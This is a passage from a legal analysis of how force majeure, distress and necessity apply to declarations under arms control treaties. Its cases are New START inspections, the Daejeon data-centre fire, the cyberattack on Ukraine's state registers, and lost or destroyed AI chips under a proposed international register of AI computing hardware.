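This patience did not extend to weapons that governments held themselves. The CACI Analyst (2015), a journal on Central Asia and the Caucasus, reported the US State Department's view that both Armenia and Azerbaijan were exceeding their arms quotas and failing to report their holdings fully. Azerbaijan could have pleaded necessity for extra tanks to match those in Nagorno-Karabakh, but that plea would not explain incomplete reporting. Force majeure could cover only the weapons Azerbaijan could not reach,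 since nothing prevented it from counting the tanks in its own barracks.

A state at war also has a military reason to keep surplus tanks that it has promised to destroy. It may say that it cannot carry out the treaty, but to rely on force majeure, it would have to show that fighting had actually stopped the work, for example by cutting crews off from the destruction sites.

### Russia's exemption of August 2022

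New START also had a clause that let either side temporarily exempt facilities from inspection in exceptional circumstances, provided that it notified the other through diplomatic channels and explained why. According to the United States, the two sides wanted the clause for sites involved in military operations unrelated to their own strategic relationship, and agreed to use it rarely. An air base supporting a war might qualify, as might a site badly damaged by a natural disaster.

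Inspections had already stopped when Russia used the clause. The two countries had agreed to suspend them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*. Neither needed an excuse for that pause because both had consented.

On 8 August 2022 Russia told the United States that it was exempting its facilities from inspections on its own initiative. *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022) cites the exemption clause and applies it to Russia's inspectable facilities generally, including those for weapons exhibitions. TASS's *Russia notifies US it is exempting its facilities from inspections* (2022) quotes the ministry's assurance that the measures were temporary.

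Russia's reasons mostly concerned travel to the United States. According to The Moscow Times (2022), the ministry complained that closed airspace and visa restrictions made it hard for Russian inspectors to work there. It also cited a new rise in American coronavirus cases and accused Washington of seeking "unilateral advantages".

The immediate cause was an American attempt to restart inspections. *Russia Further Pauses New START Inspections* (Bugos, 2022) reports that the ministry complained that the United States had tried to inspect without prior notice. But JURIST's *Russia halts nuclear arms inspections under New START treaty with US* (2022) reports that Ryabkov called the notice itself the "trigger" and "an outright provocation". The two complaints are compatible if Russia meant that Washington had sent a formal notice before the two sides had agreed to resume inspections.

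Russia followed the clause's procedure, but its reasons fit the clause poorly. It had a fair argument for exempting a bomber base it was using to attack Ukraine. That argument would not cover missile silos that played no part in the war. Russia's complaints about travel did not concern an emergency at any Russian site.

The general excuses would not have helped Russia much either. Closed airspace might have prevented Russian inspectors from reaching the United States, but it did not make it impossible for Russia to admit American inspectors. Russia's real complaint was unequal access. Refusing inspections for that reason is legally closer to a countermeasure, and Russia would have had to show that the United States had breached an obligation first.

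The clause also covered only inspections, so Russia still had to declare its weapons and report changes. This distinction is useful to a state that fears inspectors but can safely provide figures.

Bugos and Foye reported that the United States would not discuss a successor to New START until inspections resumed. In January 2023 the State Department found that Russia was not complying with its duty to allow inspections. The following month Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the whole treaty. That June the United States stopped sending most of its own notifications, which it called a lawful countermeasure.

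Russia could instead have withdrawn from the treaty. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017) describes a withdrawal clause much like the NPT's, also with three months' notice. Russia did not use it. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) dates the treaty's entry into force to 5 February 2011, with an initial term of ten years and a five-year extension agreed in 2021. The treaty therefore ran its full term and expired on 5 February 2026, without inspections having resumed. Russia's "temporary" exemption had no end date, and the exemption clause set no time limit that would have forced Russia to end the exemption or justify it again.

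### How the clauses affect the general excuses

A state that reports a lost bomber as START I required has not breached the treaty, so it needs no excuse. A loss clause permanently removes the bomber from the count, much as an entry for accidental loss removes material from nuclear accounts. Force majeure could not do this, because it does not change the number of weapons recorded for a state.

The effect of a missed deadline depends on how the clause is worded. Under START I, notice within five days was a duty, so late notice was a breach, which force majeure might excuse. Under the CFE protocol, notice within seven days was a condition for receiving credit. If a storm cut off the ministry for ten days, the state might have a valid claim of force majeure and still not meet the condition. It would have to ask the other parties to accept the late notice. Anyone drafting a rule for broken AI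 chips would also have to choose whether to make timely notice a duty or a condition.

Under Article 55, the CFE cap displaces the general rules only where the two actually conflict. A state whose depot exploded could not use force majeure to claim credit for the 61st tank, because that would contradict the 1.5 per cent limit. But if the explosion also destroyed the machinery for cutting up tanks, the state could still plead force majeure for finishing its reductions late, because the cap does not deal with delay.

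Clauses for security emergencies mainly restrict necessity, because they give the state a lawful alternative to a breach. It is harder to say whether withdrawal should also count as an alternative, since nearly every arms control treaty allows it. If it always counted, necessity would almost never be available. Three months' notice is also too slow for an attack expected next week, and the other parties might well prefer a declaration that omits one location to losing the treaty. A tribunal would therefore have good reason to give the withdrawal clause little weight in a short emergency, and more if the danger had lasted for a year.

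The general excuses remain available for events the drafters did not provide for. The accident clauses in these treaties do not cover a depot that rebels capture intact, or a cyberattack that disables the channel for sending notices. Force majeure could excuse a late notice after such a cyberattack, but probably only until the state could have delivered it by another route, such as its embassy.

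## Government records lost to fire and cyberattack: South Korea and Ukraine

A cyberattack that blocks a single notice causes only a short delay, but a fire or an intruder can destroy the records a state needs to write the notice while leaving everything listed in them intact. South Korea lost government records on a national scale in September 2025, and Ukraine lost the use of its own in December 2024. Neither loss has led to a known treaty dispute, but both governments published a good deal about what failed and how long the repairs took. This information makes it possible to test how force majeure applies when a state has lost only its data.

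### The fire at Daejeon

The National Information Resources Service houses computer systems for much of the South Korean government. On the evening of 26 September 2025, workers at its centre in Daejeon were moving lithium-ion batteries out of a fifth-floor server room when sparks started a fire. The room burned out, and by the next morning all 709 systems at the centre had stopped. According to Financial News' *BAI* (2026), after a fire at another data centre in 2022 the service had recognised the danger of keeping such batteries in server rooms and decided to move them to the basement.

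The worst loss was the G-Drive, an online drive for officials' working files. Government Technology's *How much government data was lost in a data center fire* puts the loss at 858 terabytes, from a drive that 125,000 officials used. The Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost* reported that within a week the government had concluded it could hardly recover the files, because it had no backup. According to BEST Magazine, an interior ministry source said that the drive was too large to back up and that the other 95 destroyed systems did have backups.

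In September 2026 the state auditor, the Board of Audit and Inspection, found that the centre had left the G-Drive and a fire agency database out of its backups because their data was bulky and unstructured (Kim 2026, *Herald Business*). Both sets of data are permanently lost. The board also found that 237 of the 709 systems kept their backups in the same server room as the originals. Only 54 had a disaster recovery system, and staff used just seven of these in the recovery.

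The auditors also traced the fire to the battery work, which the contractors had illegally passed down to two unregistered firms. Those firms' workers cut the power to only one of eight battery racks. The centre knew that outside workers were coming but did not check who they were. After the fire started, the centre asked firefighters not to spray water because it feared damaging the network, and they began spraying only after three hours.

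The centre had also turned away fire inspectors, saying its server rooms were a security zone. Kim dates the refusal to May 2024, but The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) puts it five months before the fire. The earlier date is more likely because the fire agency said in September 2025 that Daejeon alone had gone uninspected the previous year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National Information Resources Daejeon Center Unable to Conduct Fire Safety Inspection*.

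Full recovery took 95 days. South Korea's national AI strategy committee, in *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), records that 693 systems were running again in Daejeon by 14 November. The last 16 came back on 30 December, after engineers moved them to a centre in Daegu.

### The attack on Ukraine's registers

On 19 December 2024 a cyberattack halted the state registers of Ukraine's justice ministry, which manages about 60 databases. Olha Stefanishyna, the justice minister, blamed Russia the same day. The Security Service of Ukraine was a little more cautious, describing a hacker group of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, as its main line of enquiry. It also opened a war crimes case.

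The government promised to restore the registers in two weeks but took just over a month. The dates come from Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Ministry of Justice restores all key services of main state register* (2025) and NV's *Ukrainian state registers resume operations after cyberattack by Russia* (2025).

| Date | Registers working again | Days since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December | Powers of attorney, inheritance and special notarial forms | 11 |
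| 4 January | Births, marriages and other civil records | 16 |
| 10 January | Key services of the main state register | 22 |
| 20 January | Land and buildings, charges on movable property, debt enforcement, bankruptcy, convicted persons and others | 32 |

On 20 January staff were still entering data from the weeks of the outage, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Work of Ministry of Justice's registers fully restored after Russian cyberattack* (2025). But Ukrinform's *State registers fully restored following cyberattack, Ukrainian data remain intact* reports that Stefanishyna said the registers had lost no data.

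### Who caused the loss

Suppose the G-Drive had held South Korea's only inventory under a missile treaty, listing 412 launchers at twelve bases, with a declaration due on 31 October. Suppose also that Ukraine had kept a similar inventory in its justice ministry's registers, with a declaration due on 31 December. To plead force majeure, each state would first need an event beyond its control that was either irresistible or unforeseen.

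Ukraine could point to hostile intruders. South Korea would have more trouble, because its fire began in a government building during work that the government had ordered. Article 23 does not require the event to come from outside, and a state is not generally responsible for private contractors. But the data centre is a state body, and it chose not to check the workers and turned away the inspectors.

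Neither state could easily call the event unforeseen. Ukraine had been fighting a full-scale Russian invasion for almost three years. It would have to argue instead that the attack was irresistible, and a tribunal would want to know how the intruders got in, since a stolen password and an unknown software flaw suggest very different levels of care. South Korea knew of the risk of a battery fire, because it had ordered the work to reduce that risk. Its best answer is that the battery had passed an inspection in June, but the battery was past its recommended life of ten years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Another Lithium Battery Accident... Industry on High Alert*.

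South Korea could argue instead that nobody can stop a battery fire once it has taken hold. Even if that is true, the fire made the declaration impossible only because there was no other copy of the inventory. A copy in another city would have survived.

The missing copy is therefore the main obstacle to the plea. A list of 412 launchers fits in one spreadsheet, which a clerk could have saved on a second server in a minute. Officials might have decided in good faith that ordinary working files did not justify the expense of copying 858 terabytes, but that would not explain why the state kept its only treaty inventory on the same drive.

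Officials already knew of the weakness. An official from an agency that used the centre told the strategy committee that the agency had asked in March 2024 for a recovery system for one of its most important systems. In April the centre refused to provide one until it had settled its general policy. After such a request, a state could hardly claim that it contributed to the loss unwittingly. An editorial in Financial News (2025) attributed the lack of duplicate systems to budget constraints, but pleading a shortage of money would not help much either, because tribunals have been unsympathetic to states that could perform their obligations but found it expensive.

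The case is closer for a ministry that kept its backup in the same room as the original, which protected against a broken disk but not a fire. Whether this counts as neglect depends partly on what careful administrations normally do, and expectations are rising. Han (2026) reports in *국정자원 화재 1년…정부, 1만5천개 시스템 안정성 강화한다* that South Korea has reclassified some 15,000 state systems by importance and introduced compulsory backups and off-site copies. These national rules do not set the standard for other states, but they would make it harder for South Korea to argue before a tribunal, after a second fire, that off-site copies were too much to expect.

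The timing of the evidence matters too. On 31 October 2025 the other parties would have known about the fire and the missing backup, and, from reports such as W.Media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025), that five people faced a criminal investigation for negligence. The refused inspection was also public by then. But the auditors did not publish their full findings on the contractors and the backups until almost a year after the fire. A government that investigates itself thoroughly may therefore lose an excuse that a secretive one could keep by hiding the damaging facts. The burden of proof partly corrects this, because a secretive government also has less evidence to offer when a tribunal asks what caused the loss.

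### Counting the launchers again

A state that had taken every precaution would still have to show that it could not produce the figure. South Korea would have had five weeks between the fire and the deadline, enough time for a recount at the bases. It therefore makes no difference that engineers needed 95 days to restore the computers or that they never recovered the G-Drive.

Ukraine would have had twelve days, in the middle of a war, but the example of its notaries suggests a way to save time. The notaries continued some of their work while the registers were down, and the justice ministry said it would record everything they had done within five working days, according to NV's *Ministry of Justice restores three key registers after cyberattack* (2024). Base commanders know what is on their bases, so the defence ministry could similarly rebuild a national list from twelve local ones and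 mark any base it could not reach safely.

If a recount was impossible, how long the excuse lasted would depend on when the register was restored. An inventory in the first group of Ukrainian registers to be restored would have been available on 30 December, one day before the deadline, while one in the last group would have been three weeks late. But the ministry had at least some choice about what to repair first, and a state that leaves its treaty inventory until the end cannot blame the whole delay on the attacker. The South Korean auditors criticised a similar failure. Financial News reports that the centre had set no recovery targets and began with the most damaged rooms, so 12 of the 58 most urgent systems took more than three weeks to restore.

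A state should also distinguish a destroyed server from one that is switched off. The fire at Daejeon burned out only one server room, but all 709 systems stopped, and two days later engineers were starting to bring some back. If the inventory had been on an undamaged machine, staff might have needed only to turn that machine on and copy one file.

Ukraine's property register shows that a recount cannot replace some records. Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine* reports that nobody could buy, sell or take a long lease on real estate without access to the register, and most deals stopped. A surveyor can measure a house but cannot tell from it who the owner is. Some treaty declarations also require information that physical inspection cannot supply, such as how many launchers a state has built since 1990, how many it has sold, and when it scrapped others. Officers can count the launchers still at the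 twelve bases, but they cannot work out this history from that count if the production and sales files have burned.

Force majeure therefore covers lost information about the past better than lost information about present stocks. A state that lost its records would still have to ask its factories and foreign customers for copies, and the plea would fail if the state had destroyed the files itself, as Iraq did in 1991.

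### Records that an intruder has changed

South Korea and Ukraine knew that something was wrong. When a fire destroys a drive or an intruder deletes a table, the ministry can see the gap, declare the figure "unknown" and begin a recount. A more careful intruder might leave the register running and delete the entries for 32 launchers, a few at a time. The ministry would then declare 380 launchers instead of 412 and see no reason to check.

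This ministry may be no more careless than the one whose drive burned, but its plea is weaker because the International Law Commission dropped the wording that would have excused a state for not knowing. *Scenario 21*, a case study from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, goes further and concludes that a mistake of fact is not an excuse in the law of state responsibility. Nor can it support any of the six recognised excuses, since none of them depends on what a state believed.

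In the case study, State A attacks State B's electricity grid and plants clues implicating State C. State B believes the clues and retaliates by shutting down State C's power. The centre concludes that State B is responsible despite the deception. This conclusion is persuasive on those facts, because State B could have waited for better evidence or not retaliated at all. A ministry whose register has been altered has less choice, because the treaty requires it to file a figure by a certain date.

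The ministry can avoid the centre's objection by arguing that, whatever the official believed, nobody could have found the true number before the deadline. But only a state that could not reach its launchers can make that argument.

Once a state discovers an intrusion, it can no longer claim that it had no reason to doubt its records. Stefanishyna's assurance that the data had survived would have been useful to a Ukrainian official about to sign a treaty declaration, but not sufficient, because surviving data can still contain changes that the attacker made. The official would also have needed to know whether anyone had compared the restored register with a copy from before the intrusion, and could have asked two or three bases to count their launchers as a test.

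The precautions that protect records from fire also differ from those that reveal tampering. According to Han, South Korea plans to start continuously copying the data of 121 Daejeon systems to a second centre at Gongju by mid-2027. The records should then survive another fire at Daejeon, but if an intruder there changes a figure from 412 to 380, the system may immediately copy the false figure to Gongju.

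To detect such a change, a ministry needs old copies that nobody can overwrite. Suppose the intruder removes the 32 launchers in March, and the ministry keeps each daily copy for 90 days. By December every daily copy shows 380. If the ministry also has a January copy in a safe, a clerk can compare the two lists, find the 32 missing entries and ask why there is no order to scrap or sell them. The South Korean committee's paper requires separate backups and off-site copies even for systems that already have a live duplicate, which is sensible for this reason too. A tribunal deciding whether a state contributed to its own ignorance should therefore ask whether it kept old copies, since a live duplicate may have been useless.

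### The Tallinn Manual and the identity of the attacker

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) sets out a group of experts' views on how international law applies to cyber operations. Its Rule 19 lists the same six excuses as the Commission, including force majeure. The rule concerns acts that involve cyber operations, so it most naturally covers a state that has conducted one. It does not specifically address a declaration that is wrong because someone else attacked the declaring state's computers. Necessity also has its own rule. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, an essay on the manual's view of necessity, notes that the manual does not settle whether necessity could ever justify force.

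Many governments have also published their legal views. According to CCDCOE's *Handbook on Developing a National Position on International Law and Cyber Activities*, they generally agree that international law applies to cyber activities but disagree about how particular rules apply. For example, CCDCOE names 15 states that have expressly accepted countermeasures in response to cyber operations, while Brazil, China and Cuba have been cautious about them.

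Those statements concern retaliation. A state that has lost its inventory needs only the more modest proposition that the ordinary law of state responsibility applies in cyberspace, which the CCDCOE's analysis treats as established. If that law applies, there is no obvious reason to exclude Article 23, and the state must meet the same conditions as after a fire.

Those conditions are the same whether a criminal gang or a military intelligence agency wiped the state's register. This helps the state in practice, because proving that someone broke in is much easier than proving who did. A month after the attack on Ukraine, The Record's *Ukraine restores state registers after suspected Russian cyberattack* still described the Russian hackers as suspects. Ukraine would have needed to be right that Russia was responsible if it had withheld a declaration from Russia as a countermeasure, but evidence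 from its own servers might have been enough for a plea of force majeure.

The CCDCOE's case study mentions that a state might plead force majeure if another state coerced it into a breach, and that the coercing state alone would then be responsible. Wiping a register is not coercion of this kind because it doesn't force anyone to submit a false number. Planting a false number is closer to the deception of State B, which the analysis did not regard as coercion. By that reasoning, the attacker would be responsible for the intrusion, but the false declaration would still be the declaring state's own act.

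The attacker's identity can still affect the argument. Proof that a well-funded intelligence service broke in makes it more plausible that the state could not have prevented the attack, unless the intruders used a flaw that the ministry had known about for months. As with the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites, an attacker that is a party to the treaty has weak grounds to complain about a late figure, but the other parties are still entitled to a corrected one.

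## AI chips destroyed or broken under a proposed register

No treaty requires states to declare their AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run AI models. But researchers have proposed such a duty, and one draft is detailed enough to test against the three excuses. Because the chips are computer hardware, a fire like the one at Daejeon could destroy both the chips and the state's records of them.

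The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans. They offer the draft as an illustration and many of its numbers as guesses. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still calls the draft an example. In a version published under the same title in July, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) wrote that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

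### The draft's rules on chips

The draft measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. A set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents is a covered cluster if the chips are in one place or work together over a fast network. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in the same building are enough. Four rules matter most for lost or broken chips:

- **Register.** Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each state submits a list of the chips in its covered clusters. The list gives their location, type, quantity and connections, with serial numbers or other identifiers "where available". The state must send an "updated and accurate" version at least every 90 days.
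- **Planned transfers.** A state gives 14 days' notice before it moves chips, and waits for approval from the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate.
- **Emergency transfers.** A state that moves chips for safety or security reasons notifies the technical body and the Executive Council "as soon as practicable". The technical body then checks what happened.
- **Broken chips.** These count as working until the technical body has arranged certification of their destruction. States may not destroy chips without oversight, and may not salvage or resell parts without permission.

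The words "where available" qualify only the identifiers. A state that declares the wrong quantity by honest mistake is therefore in breach, as with the official who signed for 380 launchers.

The rule on emergency transfers covers some of the situations in which a state might otherwise plead distress or necessity. If a fire threatens a hall, the operator can move the chips first and report the move afterwards. Syria had no such permission when it moved the Douma cylinders, and even under this rule, its failure to report the move would have been a breach.

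A state at war may not want to report where it has moved its chips. The draft requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China, so if one of them is the attacker, the state cannot report the new location without the attacker receiving it. That would strengthen the state's plea of necessity for withholding the location.

The draft has no force majeure clause and no equivalent of START I's rule on lost weapons, so the general excuses would probably apply wherever they did not conflict with the draft's text.

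Under the draft's dispute clause, a state accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that fails, the matter can go to the Executive Council. The Council initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus, so either could block a finding against itself. It can call for sanctions, require a state to give up hardware, or recommend "protective actions", which may include military strikes on AI hardware. The clause does not provide for a court, so a state would have to argue force majeure before the Council, which is a political body.

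Withdrawal is not a practical alternative for a state that has lost one data centre, because it requires 12 months' notice and the state must first hand over or permanently disable all its covered clusters.

### Other proposals for chips at the end of their life

According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the main reason for strict rules on destruction is that a state could report that it had melted chips and secretly keep them. The paper describes special elimination facilities where inspectors watch the destruction or leave cameras running. Alternatively, states could be required to store old chips until they were unusable or obsolete before destroying them. The paper presents this system as feasible but does not recommend it as policy.

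These measures suit planned disposal. A missile strike destroys chips without notice and wherever they happen to be, so inspectors can only examine what is left. A mandatory storage period is more adaptable, because a state could keep the wreckage under seal until inspectors could travel safely.

Other proposals focus on tracking working chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a database of serial numbers, ownership history, declared uses and transfers. A register with only those fields would still list a crushed chip under its last owner's name. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) discusses a proposed registry that would also require owners to report when they decommission chips. The other parties would learn from such a report that a chip was no longer in use, but they would still need evidence that nobody could use it again.

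*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to confirm that none leave. A strike could destroy the cameras along with the chips, but footage already sent to another site could still show what was in the hall beforehand.

### Why routine failure is not force majeure

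Large AI systems break down often. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report on a recurring training job at Meta that used about 32,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the most common kind of AI chip. The job had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, and hardware caused 78 per cent of them. The researchers estimate that training with 100,000 GPUs would bring a failure every 18 minutes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites another estimate, of one failure every 30 minutes, and calls failures "an expected property" of training at this scale.

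A failure every 18 minutes means 80 a day, or 7,200 in a 90-day reporting period. But a state that removed one chip from its register for each failure would remove thousands that still worked. A cable or software may be at fault, and one bad server can cause several failures. Meta engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers.

A failed training job is poor evidence that a chip is dead. Even when a GPU is at fault, it may be usable again within minutes. *Leto* (2026) separates failures after which training can resume on the same hardware from "fatal" ones that require a reset, repair or replacement. Restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 per cent of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance. In a study of 256 GPUs, restarting the training processes could resolve 73 per cent of failures.

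Permanent losses are much rarer. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) followed 128 second-hand GPUs for a year and recorded 58 incidents. Eight required a replacement part, and only one of those parts was a GPU. At that rate, a register of 100,000 GPUs would lose about 190 every 90 days, although a single failure is too little evidence for a reliable estimate.

*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a much higher figure from IBM, where hardware failed at a rate of 2 to 5 per cent a month and often needed repair by the vendor. The figure does not separate chips from other parts, but it suggests that repairs would create a lot of paperwork under MIRI's draft, because sending a chip away for repair is a transfer that needs notice and approval.

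A state could not call these failures unforeseen. Under Article 23, an event is not unforeseen if it is of an easily foreseeable kind, even if nobody can predict which chip will fail on a given day. Operators know roughly how many failures to expect, and *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes a system that uses monitoring data to warn of GPU faults before engineers open a repair request.

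A memory fault does not make an accurate declaration impossible, although the state might argue, perhaps correctly, that the fault is irresistible because no technician can stop one as it happens. The broken chip is still in its rack, with its serial number, and the draft requires the state to keep listing it. If the operator then loses the chip on the way to a repair shop, the cause of the inaccuracy is poor record-keeping.

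### Data centres hit in the 2026 Gulf war

An attack on a data centre is a much better basis for claiming force majeure. According to the Hindustan Times article *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), Iran sent drones against American data centres in the Gulf the day after the United States and Israel began their strikes. More than six months later, Amazon facilities in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline.

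Chips in an offline data centre may still be intact, because a strike that cuts the power or cooling can stop undamaged machines, as the fire at Daejeon did. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility* (2026) reports that Amazon could not restore its Bahrain facility or one of its data zones in the United Arab Emirates. That establishes serious damage, but a register would need a count of the surviving chips.

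The attacker's account is even weaker evidence, because attackers have an obvious reason to exaggerate. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* reports a July announcement by Iran's Revolutionary Guards. A state could not remove a building's chips from its register based on such a claim.

The strikes also destroyed records. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports permanent losses in both countries. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* explains that copies in several facilities offer limited protection when an attacker hits more than one facility in the same region. A state that stored its chip register in two nearby data centres would have taken more care than the South Korean ministries that kept both copies in one room, but after 2026 a tribunal might expect a copy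 in another region.

Another attack on a Gulf data centre would be hard to call unforeseen. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is considering underground sites. So after a second strike, a Gulf state would have to plead an irresistible force instead. It would have a good case if the attack had overwhelmed its air defences and its own neglect had not caused the gap in its declaration.

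### A strike on 20,000 chips

Suppose MIRI's draft is in force and a state's register lists 100,000 chips, each equivalent to one H100. The state last updated the register on 1 April, so the next version is due by 30 June. On 10 June an enemy missile hits a hall that holds 20,000 of the chips. Before the deadline, crews recover 14,000 damaged chips with readable serial numbers. They find another 4,500 crushed beyond identification and no trace of the remaining 1,500.

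The state can match the 14,000 chips to its list, which leaves 6,000 serial numbers. It cannot tell which of these belong to crushed chips and which to missing ones. The totals for crushed and missing chips also depend on how accurately the crews counted the fragments. If they mistook the remains of 4,000 chips for those of 4,500, then 2,000 chips are missing rather than 1,500.

The 1,500 missing chips could form about 94 clusters of 16, the size at the draft's threshold. By the authors' estimates, one such cluster would take two years to reach the draft's AI training limit of 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. All 1,500 chips linked together would reach it in about eight days. The other parties therefore have good reason to ask where the chips are.

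The state could respond to the deadline in three ways:

| Declaration on 30 June | Breach of the draft | Possible excuse |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 chips | Omits 20,000 chips whose destruction nobody has certified | None: the state could have listed them |
| 100,000 chips, with 20,000 marked "status unknown" | Correct total, but incomplete details | Force majeure for details nobody can establish |
| Nothing on time | Misses the 90-day deadline | Force majeure, only while the state cannot send a declaration |

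#### Declaring 80,000 chips

An official might enter 80,000 chips in good faith, thinking that the register should list only working ones. That is a mistake about the law, and force majeure does not cover such mistakes.

The draft's rule covers chips that are "broken, defective, surplus, or otherwise decommissioned", and the state could argue that a chip blown to dust is none of these. That argument might remove the 1,500 missing chips from the count, leaving 98,500, but those are the chips whose destruction the state is least able to prove. The argument does not apply to the 14,000 chips that crews have collected and identified.

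A figure of 80,000 also doesn't show the most important thing, whether the missile destroyed the 1,500 chips or officials had moved them to a secret site the week before. If officials knew they had moved the chips, no excuse would cover the false figure.

The state can lower its declared total as inspectors do their work. Once the technical body certifies that the 14,000 identified chips were destroyed, the state can declare 86,000. If the technical body also accepts the crushed remains, the state can declare 81,500. It can declare 80,000 only after the technical body decides what to do about the missing chips.

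#### Declaring 100,000 chips, with 20,000 "status unknown"

This declaration gives the total that the draft requires. The draft does not require each chip's condition, so "status unknown" adds information, but the label is too broad. By 30 June the state knows what happened to 14,000 of the chips and where they are. The state should list those chips separately, with their serial numbers and storage location.

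For the other 6,000, the state can list the serial numbers, explain that it cannot match those numbers to particular remains, and report about 4,500 crushed chips at the site. But it cannot say where the missing 1,500 are now. If a thorough search has failed, force majeure is a good excuse for that omission, because no amount of effort would let officials report the location. The plea would be weaker if the state had left the rubble unguarded for a week and looters might have taken the chips.

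The state would also have to prove that the hall held 20,000 chips when the missile struck. The draft would help, because it requires continuous monitoring of covered clusters, possibly with cameras and power measurements. If the hall was drawing its normal power a minute before the strike, someone had probably not already removed 1,500 chips.

Inspectors could check a random sample of the 14,000 recovered chips instead of examining them all. The 2023 paper on nuclear verification gives a formula for the sample size. If a share *s* of the items is false, the number of checks needed for a probability *p* of finding at least one is log(1 − *p*) ÷ log(1 − *s*). Suppose the state had hidden 1,500 good chips and put their serial numbers on scrap among the 14,000. Inspectors who could recognise a false chip would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one in 21 random checks.

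#### Declaring nothing on time

The missile hit only one hall and left the other 80,000 chips unaffected. The technical body already has the April register, so a short letter that reports the strike and repeats the earlier entries would meet most of the state's duty. Force majeure would cover only the period when the state could not send that letter.

Staying silent is also risky. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a treaty could make refusal to cooperate itself a violation, and that other states could presume that the refusal hides something worse. Under MIRI's dispute clause, any party could complain on 1 July and demand clarification within five days. The state could not finish searching the rubble by then, but it could explain what it had found so far.

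#### Clearing the rubble

The enemy destroyed the chips without oversight, but that was not the state's own conduct, so the state is not in breach. The state can, however, be responsible for what its rescue crews do. Suppose a bulldozer driver crushes 300 recoverable chips to reach people trapped under the hall. Distress would almost certainly excuse destroying those chips without inspectors present, but it would not excuse a contractor who sold the fragments for scrap the following week.

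### Is it fair to count destroyed chips as working?

At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the hall's 20,000 chips were worth about $625 million. The state has lost them through no fault of its own and may reasonably object to a rule that makes it declare the wrecked chips as if they still worked.

The rule is less of a burden on the state than it first appears. The draft does not limit how many chips a state may hold, so a destroyed or broken chip does not count against a cap the way a wrecked bomber did under New START. The state must still store and guard the wreckage, and it cannot sell the parts. The Executive Council may also limit chip production to replacements and modest growth. A state whose register still shows 100,000 working chips could then find it harder to justify 20,000 new ones.

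A delay in certification could be dangerous if another party fired the missile and claimed to be taking a protective action. Under the draft, such an action must end once there is "verified surrender or destruction" of the clusters it targets. Until someone verifies that the chips are destroyed, the attacker can claim that it still has a target.

There are still good reasons for the rule. Without it, a state could hide chips and report them destroyed, and many chips that owners throw away still work. *DumpsterCluster* describes a system built from discarded GPUs, costing about 60 dollars each, that ran a language model with 70 billion parameters. MIRI researchers suggest that governments buy broken chips cheaply and certify their destruction, so that nobody repairs them for use in an unmonitored facility.

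For the 14,000 identified chips, the rule is fair if inspectors come promptly. They can check a sample, watch crews shred the rest and issue a certificate. The 4,500 crushed chips need an agreed method of counting remains, which the draft leaves to a future annex. Certification would also need some protection from political vetoes, because any member of the Executive Council can block the technical body's decisions. An attacker with a seat on the Council could use its veto to keep its victim's destroyed chips on the register indefinitely.

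The objection is strongest for the 1,500 missing chips. Nobody can certify that a chip was destroyed if there are no remains, so on a literal reading the state would have to declare them as working chips forever. Force majeure would not remove them from the register.

A better rule would put such chips in a separate category, much as nuclear accounts have an entry for accidental losses. The state would report them as "presumed destroyed", and the technical body would keep their serial numbers on a watch list. The entries could expire once the chips were obsolete. A MIRI paper puts the usual life of an AI chip at only a few years, so the state would not have to list them for long.

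The number of chips a state may write off in this way is harder to decide. The CFE treaty's cap of 1.5 per cent would allow 1,500 on a register of 100,000, which looks risky when that many chips could pass MIRI's training limit so quickly. But the same cap would be fairly safe under the 2023 paper's assumption that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips working for a year. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also expects some computing capacity to remain unaccounted for, and aims to reduce it to roughly the level of other marginal sources, such as consumer chips.

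A watch list would limit the damage from a wrong guess, but only if someone checked it. If one of the 1,500 serial numbers turned up in a working server two years later, the state would have to explain whether looters had taken the chip from the rubble or officials had removed it before the missile struck.

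## AI chips that cannot be traced: smuggling, resale and old stock

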